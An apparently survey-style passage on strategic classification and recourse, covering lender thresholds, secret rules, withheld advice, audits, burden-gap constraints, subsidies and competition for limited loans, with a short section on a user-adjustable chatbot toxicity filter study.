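In Hu and colleagues' model, a person's original score determines whether they are qualified. Suppose that everyone who starts at 60 or above would repay and nobody else would. Raising a score costs members of the advantaged group 0.04 per point, and they can move 25 points. It costs members of the disadvantaged group 0.08 per point, and they can move 12.5. A threshold of 85 would sort the advantaged group perfectly and one of 72.5 would sort the disadvantaged group perfectly, but the lender has to use the same threshold for both.

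| Threshold | Advantaged people wrongly accepted | Disadvantaged people wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 72.5 | Those who start between 47.5 and 60 | None |
| 80 | Those who start between 55 and 60 | Those who start between 60 and 67.5 |
| 85 | None | Those who start between 60 and 72.5 |

A threshold below 72.5 would admit more unqualified people without admitting any more qualified ones, and a threshold above 85 would reject more qualified people without stopping any more gaming. A sensible lender therefore stays within this range, where every false positive is in the advantaged group and every false negative is in the disadvantaged one. These errors occur even though the lender knows each group's costs exactly. Hu and colleagues prove that the same pattern holds for rules that use several features, provided that costs are linear.

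In this example, the errors cover 12.5 points of the scale whichever threshold the lender chooses. If the groups are equally large and their scores evenly spread, a lender that only counts errors has no preference among the thresholds. But most lenders lose more on a default than they earn on a repaid loan, so they would choose 85, and all of their mistakes would be wrongful rejections of disadvantaged people. Hu and colleagues find that a lender that only counts errors also chooses the strictest threshold if points are harder to gain near the top of the scale.

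Two of their assumptions may not hold in lending. The first is that every change is at least as hard for the disadvantaged group as for the other group, which is false if some feature is easier for disadvantaged applicants to change. The second is that the right cut-off for the disadvantaged group is no higher than for the other group. That fits their example of college admissions, but the credit data described earlier suggest that it may be false for some loans. Real scores also don't perfectly predict who will repay, so a real lender will wrongly approve some applicants and wrongly reject others in both groups. The balance between these two errors shifts when changing features is harder for one group.

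### Keeping the rule secret

A lender might hope that people can't game a threshold they don't know. Ghalme and colleagues measure what this does to its accuracy with the price of opacity,

$$\text{POP} = \text{err}(f, \hat f) - \text{err}(f, f).$$

Here $f$ is the real classifier and $\hat f$ is what applicants believe it to be. The first term is the lender's error rate when applicants respond to $\hat f$, and the second is its error rate when they know $f$. If the first is higher, secrecy makes the lender less accurate.

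In one case from the research, a lender first makes its classifier robust to manipulation, for instance by raising the threshold to 85, and then hides the classifier. A qualified applicant at 70 must now move to 85 to be accepted. If she thinks the threshold is 80, she makes the effort to reach 80 and the lender still rejects her. The higher threshold made sense only because people would respond to it correctly, and secrecy prevents that.

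Ghalme and colleagues prove that keeping a rule secret raises its error rate if secrecy changes more than twice as many decisions as the public rule gets wrong. Suppose the public rule is wrong about 5 percent of people, and secrecy changes the decision for 16 percent, in each case from acceptance to rejection. At most 5 of those 16 points can be corrections, because the public rule made no more mistakes than that. The other 11 or more are qualified people who are wrongly rejected, so the error rate rises by at least 6 points.

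A test on 20,222 loan applications from Prosper, a US peer-to-peer lending platform, simulated how applicants would respond to the robust classifier. When applicants knew the classifier, it was about as accurate as an ordinary one on unmanipulated data, at roughly 84 percent. When they had to infer it from a few examples, accuracy was about 9 percentage points lower, and even with 4,096 examples each, it was about 4 points lower. With few examples, roughly half of the qualified applicants were rejected under secrecy but would have been approved under the public rule. The test counted applicants as qualified if Prosper's own risk score for them was good, and didn't use repayment data.

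The data also include Prosper's social network, so Ghalme and colleagues could simulate what individual users would learn from their contacts. One user, whose contacts included both approved and refused borrowers, correctly worked out that she would get a loan without changing anything. Another user would also have been approved without changes, but the lender had refused all but one of her contacts. She misjudged the rule, changed her features and lost the loan. Keeping the rule secret can therefore produce a false negative even when the classifier would have classified the person correctly.

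A secret rule favours people who know many borrowers with mixed results, and organised groups like the volunteers who studied SCHUFA's score. Some of these people will be unqualified, and secrecy does little to stop them. Income probably matters too. Milli and colleagues cite research on high-achieving students from poor families, many of whom don't apply to selective colleges that would cost them less, apparently because they lack information.

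Secrecy also makes it harder for the institution to learn from its mistakes. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) models people who can't see the current rule and respond to a weighted average of past ones, with older rules counting for less. If each step back in time multiplies a rule's weight by $\gamma$, the worst-case limit on the institution's mistakes can grow by a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 10 when $\gamma$ is 0.9.

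Opacity can reduce an institution's errors, though, if the people who guess wrong about its rule are mostly unqualified. *Ambiguous Strategic Classification* (Hikri and Rosenfeld, 2026) considers an institution that announces a set of possible rules and privately chooses one. In the paper's example, an employer says its coding interview will test either problem-solving or knowledge of algorithms. Candidates who are strong in both have little to do, while those who know only one must prepare for the other and may decide it isn't worth the effort. The model assumes that people change their features only if they would then be accepted under every possible rule. Under that assumption, the institution's decisions can be more accurate with partial secrecy than with either full disclosure or full secrecy.

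Suppose the lender announces that its threshold lies between 60 and 85, but uses 60. Cautious applicants below 60 can't afford to reach 85, so they stay where they are, just as they would if 85 were the public threshold. A qualified applicant at 65 gets her loan if she does nothing, but if she moves to 85 to be safe, she pays 0.8 unnecessarily. The arrangement stops working once people notice that applicants in the sixties are getting loans. Hikri and Rosenfeld prove that for a given rule, a wider set of possibilities never reduces social burden. They add that an institution with more freedom to be vague may choose a different rule, so the burden could still fall overall.

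### Withholding advice

A lender can also decline to tell rejected applicants what they should change. Chen and colleagues argue that lenders who care only about their own utility will often do this, because rejected applicants share the advice they get and others copy it.

In this model, the bank chooses which rejected applicants to advise. It recommends a real change, such as paying off debt, that makes the applicant more likely to repay. Some applicants who receive advice make it public, and some whom the bank accepted from the start publish their profiles. Anyone can then misreport their features to match a published profile. A recommended profile is especially useful to copy because it describes someone who only just gets in.

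Suppose a real improvement costs 0.04 per point, and a convincing lie costs 0.5 plus 0.01 per point of exaggeration. The bank tells an applicant with a score of 50 how to reach 60. Improving honestly costs her 0.4 and lying would cost 0.6, so she follows the advice and then posts it on a forum. Another applicant has a score of 20. Before her post, the only accepted applicant he knew of had a score of 80, and claiming that person's features would have cost him 1.1, too much to be worthwhile. Claiming her improved features costs him 0.9, so he lies and gets a loan.

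The bank gains 1 from a repaid loan and loses 1 from a default. If an applicant who followed the bank's advice now has a 55 percent chance of repaying, the bank's expected gain on her is 0.1. If another applicant copies her but has only a 20 percent chance of repaying, the bank's expected loss on him is 0.6, which cancels out the gain from six applicants like her. Choosing the best set of people to advise is NP-hard, but Chen and colleagues show that standard methods can find a good approximation.

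Withholding advice also costs applicants money. If the threshold is 60 but the lowest published profile is 70, everyone who aims for 70 pays 0.4 for ten unnecessary points. An honest applicant at 40 could have got in for 0.8 but gives up because she thinks it will cost 1.2.

Chen and colleagues ran simulations on three datasets covering bar exam results, incomes and German loans. They gave people random costs and let each accepted or recommended profile become public with 70 percent probability. As the bank advised a larger share of rejected applicants, the share who made real improvements generally fell and the share who misreported rose. Groups often differed, by race in the bar exam data, by sex in the income data and by age in the loan data. Subsidies for real improvement countered the shift towards misreporting.

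These results don't show that advice is bad for people whom the bank wrongly rejected. The bank wants to prevent misreporting, the only manipulation in this model, because most rejected people are unqualified. A qualified person who is approved and repays counts in the bank's favour, but rescuing her is not itself a goal in the model. Suppose the applicant at 50 was always certain to repay. Advising her then gains the bank a full 1, enough to cover the loss from one copier, but the bank can't know she is certain to repay when it decides whom to advise.

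The argument for secrecy is also strongest for features that applicants report themselves. An applicant can easily copy someone else's stated income, but card companies report card balances to the credit bureau. A lender therefore has less reason to keep quiet about balances than about income. Chen and colleagues themselves suggest that a bank might limit its advice to people whose features are harder to fake, which US law allows.

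### Auditing what applicants report

A lender can check whether applicants really did what they say, instead of hiding how to qualify. Estornell, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing Recourse through Auditing in Strategic Classification*, model a lender that has a limited number of audits and announces in advance how it will audit applications. Anyone it catches misreporting loses the loan and pays a fine.

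If acceptance is worth 1, the fine is $C$ and the chance of an audit is $p$, lying has an expected cost of $p(1 + C)$. Applicants improve instead when that costs less. With a fine of 1 and audits of 25 percent of accepted applications, lying costs 0.5. An applicant at 50 who can improve for 0.4 does so, while an applicant at 40, for whom improving costs 0.8, lies. If audits rise to 45 percent, lying costs 0.9 and both improve. For an applicant at 20, improving costs more than acceptance is worth, so he lies until the expected cost of lying exceeds 1 and then gives up.

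Estornell and colleagues prove that the lender should audit all accepted applications with the same probability. Liars would claim whichever profile the lender checks least, so extra checks on other profiles would be wasted. This policy is best both for a lender maximising its own utility and for one that wants as many people as possible to improve.

This approach burdens qualified people much less than raising the threshold does. The threshold stays at 60, so the applicant at 70 still doesn't have to do anything extra. A borrower with a thin file who really opens a card would pass a reliable audit. Only a qualified person who would have lied is worse off, since she now has to make a real change or go without the loan. In *Collective dynamics of strategic classification*, perfect detection of faking also reversed the drift towards strict lending. From 96 percent of starting points, the simulation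 ended with moderate lenders, good borrowers who made no extra effort and bad borrowers who improved.

Audits can correct some false negatives directly. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026) point out in *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* that a lender without audits has to ignore or underweight any feature that is easy to fake, even if it predicts repayment well. This hurts honest applicants whom the feature would have helped. If the lender checks bank statements, it can give weight to savings, which a credit file doesn't show. A borrower with savings and an almost empty file might then get a loan without changing anything.

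Estornell and colleagues prove that as audits or fines increase, applicants' average utility falls and the lender's rises. Total fines are highest at moderate levels of auditing, when the lender catches many liars but doesn't deter them. The paper's simulations on four datasets showed the same pattern.

They also assume that audits never make mistakes. Chen and colleagues object that real audits can flag truthful people, who would then face large fines. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti include such errors in their model and find that welfare is highest when the lender audits just enough to deter faking. In their example, an applicant loses 0.6 in payoff if she earns a real credential, 0.3 if she overstates her income and 0.2 if she overstates her assets. She loses another 2 if she is caught instead of accepted. If the lender detects 5 percent of fakes, she overstates her assets because that has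 the smallest expected loss, 0.3 in total. At 40 percent, that loss rises to 1.0, so she earns the credential instead.

But a 40 percent detection rate is more than the lender needs. Overstating assets stops being worthwhile at a detection rate of 20 percent, where $0.2 + 2p$ reaches 0.6, and overstating income stops being worthwhile at 15 percent. Suppose an audit always catches a lie but also wrongly flags 2 percent of the honest people it checks. Auditing 20 percent of 1,000 honest applicants then produces four false accusations, while auditing 40 percent produces eight without deterring anyone else.

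The lender could save money on inspections and get the same deterrence by auditing only 2 percent of applicants and making the loss from being caught ten times as large. It would falsely accuse a tenth as many people, but each would lose ten times as much, which could bankrupt someone who had told the truth. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti find that a firm that doesn't bear the harm of false accusations prefers severe penalties and few checks, while a planner who counts that harm prefers lighter penalties and more checks. The people at greatest risk are probably those with messy records, whom lenders are also more likely to reject wrongly. Researchers have not fully settled how best to audit when checks are unreliable, and *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) lists noisy or partial verification among its open problems.

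Even a perfect audit catches only false statements. An unqualified borrower who actually opens a card and lowers her balance will pass. Audits are usually no help on a social network, because an abuser who respells a slur hasn't reported anything false. The platform can only make its filter stricter or add the new spelling to it, and either change can also catch the activist.

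## Designing decision rules that make correction cheaper

An institution can make correction easier for the people it wrongly rejects by changing its rule so that fewer of them fall short, or by reducing the effort or expense of each change to their features. Either approach can also let in more unqualified people.

### Limiting the burden gap

Keswani and Celis look for the most accurate classifier whose burden gap stays within a chosen limit. For a lender that uses a single score, with a fixed price per point in each group, the problem is

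$$\min_{\tau_0,\,\tau_1} \; \text{error}(\tau_0,\tau_1) \quad \text{subject to} \quad k_0 S_0 - k_1 S_1 \le g.$$

As before, $\tau_z$ is the threshold for group $z$, $S_z$ is the average shortfall over all its members, and $k_z$ is their cost per point. If $g = 0$, group 0 can't have a higher average cost than group 1.

The lender needs to know each applicant's group and a range for what a point costs in that group. A wider range makes the constraint stricter. Suppose a point costs between 0.03 and 0.05 in both groups. To be sure of avoiding a gap, the lender must plan for a cost of 0.05 in group 0 and 0.03 in group 1, which means cutting group 0's average shortfall to 60 percent of group 1's.

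On the Federal Reserve credit scores, the most accurate pair of thresholds that met a limit of zero classified 86 percent of people correctly, compared with 88 percent for the best pair without a limit. The burden gap was −0.21 points, so the average shortfall was slightly smaller for Black people than for White people. When Keswani and Celis applied the limit only to people who repaid, accuracy was again 86 percent and the gap was −0.03.

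On the Californian income data, the limit reduced accuracy from 84 to 82 percent and the burden gap from 2.23 to 0.04. But the classifier then selected Black people at a rate 24 percentage points higher than White people, probably because of the assumption that every change is twice as burdensome for Black people. To equalise the average burden, the classifier had to bring the Black group's average shortfall down to half the White group's, which is hard to do without rejecting far fewer Black people. If the real ratio were smaller than two, the same classifier would leave White people with the larger burden.

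Any single threshold places a larger burden on a group whose scores are lower throughout the range, so a lender usually needs separate thresholds to close the gap. For example, if each member of one group scores ten points below a counterpart in the other, a threshold of 50 for the lower-scoring group and 60 for the other would equalise their burdens. Keswani and Celis prove that some pair of thresholds even reverses the gap.

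Separate thresholds are often illegal, however. Hu and colleagues say that institutions can very rarely apply different rules to different groups, especially when the law protects those groups. In the US, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits lenders from treating applicants differently because of race or sex, and the July 2026 changes to Regulation B leave less room for special credit programmes. Social networks often can't set separate thresholds by race because they don't know their users' race. Even where separate thresholds are legal, a lower threshold for a group that defaults more often at the same score would lead to more defaults, which hurt borrowers as well as lenders.

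### Giving costly mistakes more weight

Barrainkua and colleagues propose a training method that doesn't use group membership. They call it MISOB, for "minimax social burden". It repeats a short loop:

1. Train an ordinary classifier.
2. For each qualified person it rejects, calculate the cost of the change that a recourse method recommends.
3. Give more weight to the people with the highest costs.
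4. Retrain the classifier with the new weights, and go back to step 2.

The weight of person $i$ is

$$w_i = 1 + \alpha N \frac{b_i}{\sum_j b_j},$$

where $N$ is the number of people in the training data and $b_i$ is the person's burden, which is zero for anyone who is unqualified or already accepted. The setting $\alpha$ determines how much extra weight there is to share out.

Suppose the data contain ten people and $\alpha$ is 0.3, the value Barrainkua and colleagues used in their main tests. The classifier rejects two qualified people, who would need 0.4 and 0.8 units of effort to be accepted. The extra weight adds up to 3, so the first person gets 1 and the second gets 2. This brings their total weights to 2 and 3, while everyone else has a weight of 1. Rejecting the second person again would count as much as three ordinary mistakes, so the next classifier is more likely to accept her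 as she is.

The table shows results for racial groups in the same older income dataset, averaged over ten runs. The recourse method was Growing Spheres, which searches further and further from a person's current features until it finds a point the classifier accepts.

| Training | Accuracy | Worst-off group's burden | Burden gap | Lowest true positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.81 | 4.56 | 0.03 | 0.27 |
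| Equalised true positive rates | 0.80 | 4.96 | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| MISOB | 0.82 | 3.01 | 0.85 | 0.52 |

MISOB reduced the worst-off group's burden by a third without losing accuracy. Equalising true positive rates didn't reduce that burden, though those results again varied a lot between runs. MISOB also reduced the worst-off group's burden with the two other recourse methods, and when Barrainkua and colleagues grouped people by gender or by race and gender together. Because the training doesn't use group membership, one classifier served for all these comparisons.

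However, the burden gap grew from 0.03 to 0.85. Subtracting the gap from the worst-off group's burden shows that the best-off group's burden fell from about 4.53 to 2.16. Every group was better off, but the best-off group gained the most. A regulator who looked only at the gap would have preferred the original classifier.

For example, two groups might each contain ten qualified people, with a cost of 0.04 for each point by which a person raises their score. In the first group one person scores 40, in the second two people score 50, and everyone else scores above 60. At a threshold of 60, each group has a burden of 0.08, so there is no gap. If the lender lowers the threshold to 50, the first group's burden falls to 0.04 and the second group's to zero. This creates a gap of 0.04, although no qualified person's cost rises. Keswani and Celis's constraint would rule out the lower threshold if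 the first group were the protected one.

With MISOB, the classifier accepted many more qualified people, but its accuracy rose by only about one percentage point, so new false positives must have cancelled out most of the gain. A lender that loses nine times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan would probably reject that tradeoff. Larger values of $\alpha$ helped the worst-off group more, but values above 0.5 could reduce accuracy.

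MISOB also requires the true labels of people the lender previously refused. The lender would have to estimate these from those people's other debts or from trial loans. Otherwise, MISOB would have few false negatives to weight.

### Adding burden to the training objective

Levanon and Rosenfeld (2021), in *Strategic Classification Made Practical*, train a classifier on the features people would have after responding to it. They add a penalty $R$ for harm to the people it classifies:

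$$\min_f \sum_i L(\Delta_f(x_i), y_i; f) + \lambda R(f).$$

$\Delta_f(x_i)$ is person $i$'s best response, $L$ measures the error in predicting their true label $y_i$, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. Training usually improves a classifier through many small adjustments, but a best response can jump when a person decides that a change is worth making. Levanon and Rosenfeld therefore replace the best response with a smooth approximation during training.

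A classifier can be penalized for low average utility, for social burden, or for rejecting people both before and after they respond. Only the social burden penalty is limited to qualified people. The other two also fall when the classifier accepts an unqualified person, and only the error term penalizes that mistake.

In a test on credit card data, mild versions of all three penalties greatly improved outcomes for users with little or no loss of accuracy. This result is especially relevant to gaming because the test measured accuracy after people had changed their features. Barrainkua and colleagues, and apparently Keswani and Celis, measured accuracy on the original features.

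The result is consistent with Milli and colleagues' theorem that a threshold which is more accurate once people respond also imposes a higher social burden. The theorem doesn't establish how much accuracy an institution must give up to reduce the burden, and near the most accurate rule it may be very little. Suppose a lender whose most accurate threshold is 85 lowers it to 83. The people this lets in started between 58 and 60, and nearly half of them would repay, so accuracy barely changes. Most of the people who move to the threshold need to gain two fewer points, which saves them 0.08 of the loan's value.

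All these methods depend on knowing how much it costs people to change their features. Levanon and Rosenfeld also propose training for the worst case within a range of possible costs. In a simulation where the institution's estimate was four times the true cost, training with the estimate gave 74 percent accuracy, and training for the worst case gave 91 percent. Training with the true cost gave close to 100 percent.

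Sometimes an institution can itself set how hard it is for people to change their features. A bank that issues credit cards, for example, influences how hard it is to get one. Levanon and Rosenfeld let a simulated institution choose how hard each feature was to change in order to improve its predictions. Accuracy rose from 72 to 97 percent, but the institution achieved this by making the most informative feature much harder to change. An institution that cares only about accuracy may therefore use this control to make correction harder.

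### Letting users adjust a filter

A platform can also let the person affected by a filter change its threshold. Chien, McKee and colleagues (2024), in *Recourse for Reclamation*, tried this with a chatbot whose toxicity filter scored phrases in its answers from 0 to 1. The filter let through anything below 0.35 and always blocked anything at 0.7 or above. For answers in between, the user saw which phrases were flagged and why, and could read the answer and allow such phrases in future.

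The pilot study recruited 30 volunteers at Google DeepMind and analysed results for 27. Each had two conversations of up to ten minutes about identity with Chinchilla, a 2022 language model. One conversation used the adjustable filter and the other a fixed one.

| Measure | Fixed filter | Adjustable filter |
|---|---|---|
| Times the filter intervened per conversation | 4.8 | 2.4 |
| Usability score out of 100 | 58.9 | 66.8 |

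Whenever the adjustable filter offered a flagged answer, users chose to read it. They allowed similar phrases in future 68.3 percent of the time, refused 14.5 percent of the time and put off the decision the rest of the time. But they felt less able to modify the chatbot's responses than with the fixed filter. Chien and colleagues suggest that the new controls may have raised expectations that the chatbot didn't meet.

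With the fixed filter, a user who wanted a blocked answer had to find another way to ask. One participant found that questions about race and LGBT rights mostly produced "I don't know", and talked about class instead. The adjustable filter could reduce that effort to a click, and the platform could offer it without knowing which group a user belonged to or how hard they found it to work around the filter.

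Chien and colleagues point out that they learned little about the marginalised users the filter is meant to help, because their volunteers worked at a technology company and were interested in responsible AI. Chatbots have also changed a great deal since Chinchilla. Choosing the limits is a more lasting problem. The score measures how likely a phrase is to be offensive, not how offensive it is, so a severe insult could fall in the adjustable range if the filter is unsure about it.

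The design corrects what one person reads, so it wouldn't restore an activist's post to everyone's feed. A social network could let each reader choose a threshold, and the post would reach those who chose a lenient one. Abusive posts would reach them too, but they would have accepted that risk. Lending has no equivalent, because applicants who could set their own threshold would all choose the lowest one and the lender would bear the losses.

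### When subsidies help and when they backfire

Someone could pay part of the cost of meeting the rule instead of changing it. Hu and colleagues consider an institution that pays a fixed share of the disadvantaged group's costs. The institution chooses the share and the threshold together to minimise its errors plus what it spends on the subsidy.

In their main example, scores run from 0 to 1 and are evenly spread in both groups. Advantaged people are qualified at 0.4 or above, and disadvantaged people at 0.3 or above. Without a subsidy, the institution's best threshold is about 0.398. It classifies every disadvantaged person correctly but wrongly accepts advantaged people whose scores start between 0.272 and 0.4.

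With a subsidy, the institution pays about 44 percent of the disadvantaged group's costs and raises the threshold to 0.546. It now classifies the whole advantaged group correctly, but wrongly rejects disadvantaged people who start between 0.3 and 0.348. Others get in but bear higher costs. By Hu and colleagues' cost formula, the cost to a disadvantaged person who starts at 0.35 rises from 0.47 to 0.99, even after the subsidy. The change benefits the institution but nobody in either group.

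The institution raises the threshold because the subsidy helps unqualified people too. If it paid the same subsidy and kept the threshold at 0.398, disadvantaged people who started as low as about 0.23 could afford to reach it. Hu and colleagues note that an institution can avoid the harm by keeping its decision rule unchanged when it introduces a subsidy. It would then have to accept more false positives.

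Chen and colleagues reach a more hopeful conclusion. In their model, subsidies lead more people to improve and reduce the extra cost that applicants bear when a bank withholds advice. The bank also gains under some conditions on costs. The two models rest on very different assumptions.

| Assumption | Hu and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays | The institution | A third party, such as a government |
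| Who benefits directly | The disadvantaged group | Any applicant who improves |
| What the subsidy covers | Changes that leave the true label alone | Real improvement, but not misreporting |
| What the institution can change | Its threshold | Whom it advises, but not its classifier |

The last two rows seem to matter most. Chen and colleagues' subsidy makes improving cheaper without changing how hard it is to lie, so some people who would have lied improve instead. Because the classifier is fixed, the bank can't respond by raising its threshold, which might take away some of what applicants gained. A bank that could raise its threshold would have less reason to do so, though, because the people who improve are better risks.

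Small subsidies can widen the difference between groups. In Chen and colleagues' simulations, a small subsidy sometimes led only people whose costs were already low to improve, and most of them belonged to the advantaged group. Large subsidies narrowed the difference. When improvement became nearly free, almost everyone improved and almost nobody misreported. The paper leaves open how to weigh a subsidy's cost against its benefits.

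### Keeping gaming expensive

Keswani and Celis acknowledge that reducing the cost of manipulation could lead to more gaming. They reply that gaming happens because classifiers rely on noisy features, and that noisy features don't justify higher costs for one group than another. This is a good argument for equal costs, but a lender could equalise costs at a high or low level, and low costs make gaming easier for everybody.

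Suppose the price of a point falls from 0.04 to 0.02 for all applicants. They can now gain up to 50 points instead of 25, so a threshold of 60 lets in anyone who starts at 10 or above. To keep out people who start below 60, the lender would need a threshold of 110, but the scale ends at 100. Suppose it raises its threshold from 85 to 100. A qualified applicant who starts at 70 pays 0.6 before and after these changes, while one who starts at 90 used to pay nothing and now pays 0.2. Even with a threshold of 100, the lender accepts applicants who start between 50 and 60, most of whom will default.

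Making correction easier works better when unqualified people can't use the same help. For example, a public programme that paid tenants' fees for reporting rent to a credit bureau would mainly benefit tenants who pay on time. In content moderation, faster appeals would help activists more than abusers, because an appeal checks whether the post really breaks the rules.

Efthymiou, Fedorova and Podimata (2025), in *Desirable Effort Fairness and Optimality Trade-offs in Strategic Learning*, build a similar distinction into the decision rule. An outside party, such as a regulator, scores each feature by how desirable it is for people to improve it. The institution then looks for the best rule that keeps the gap between groups' incentives for desirable effort below a limit. The constraint gives little weight to changes with low scores, such as opening credit cards that don't make anyone a safer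 borrower.

In tests on income data, this constraint reduced accuracy most when the groups already differed on the desirable features. For example, if a regulator wants to encourage education and one group finds it much harder to get, equal incentives may require a less accurate rule. A regulator could instead require only that the disadvantaged group's incentives be at least as strong as the other group's. This makes the best rule too hard to compute exactly, so Efthymiou and colleagues find an approximation and bound how much worse it can be.

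This approach does little for a qualified borrower with a thin file, who has nothing to improve. She would gain more from a rule that accepted her without requiring her to change anything, which is the goal of MISOB.

### When places are limited

Many institutions can't accept everyone who reaches the threshold. A university has a fixed number of places, and a bank may have a fixed amount to lend. Suppose 100 people apply for 40 loans, and the 40th-best applicant scores just over 60. The lender tells 30 of the rejected applicants to reach 60, and they all do. The original 40 still score higher, so the lender rejects all 30 again, even though they did what it told them to do.

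Jabbari (2026), in *Algorithmic Recourse Under Competition*, tested this on four real and two simulated datasets. Advising people to reach the old threshold cost them money but barely raised their chance of acceptance. Jabbari's alternative anticipates the new threshold when choosing whom to advise and what score they should aim for. It weighs the average cost to rejected people against the share eventually accepted. It requires the institution to know each person's costs and budget, and assumes that everyone follows the advice.

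Giving everyone the same higher target often worked best when the aim was to get a small or moderate share of rejected people accepted. Personalised targets got the most people accepted but required larger changes to their features. In one test on income data, a personalised policy got 51.4 percent of rejected people accepted, with an average distance of 1.11 between their old and new features. A single target for everyone got about as many accepted with a distance of 0.61.

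Advising fewer people can also prevent waste. In one simulated population, extending personalised advice to every rejected person who could reach the old threshold raised the average cost from 0.148 to 0.223, but raised the share accepted only from 13.9 to 14.4 percent.

However, choosing whom to advise can create new inequalities. On another income dataset, the policy advised 83.9 percent of eligible rejected men and 66.7 percent of eligible rejected women. It raised the acceptance rate by 23.1 percentage points among rejected men and 11.4 among rejected women. The objective did not require equal treatment, so an institution that wanted it would have to add a constraint.

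Jabbari counts a success whenever an initially rejected person is later accepted, whether or not the rejection was a mistake. But when the number of loans is fixed, each newly accepted person displaces someone the lender would otherwise have accepted. Replacing a borrower who would default with one who would repay corrects two errors, while replacing one borrower who would repay with another only shifts the wrongful rejection to someone else.
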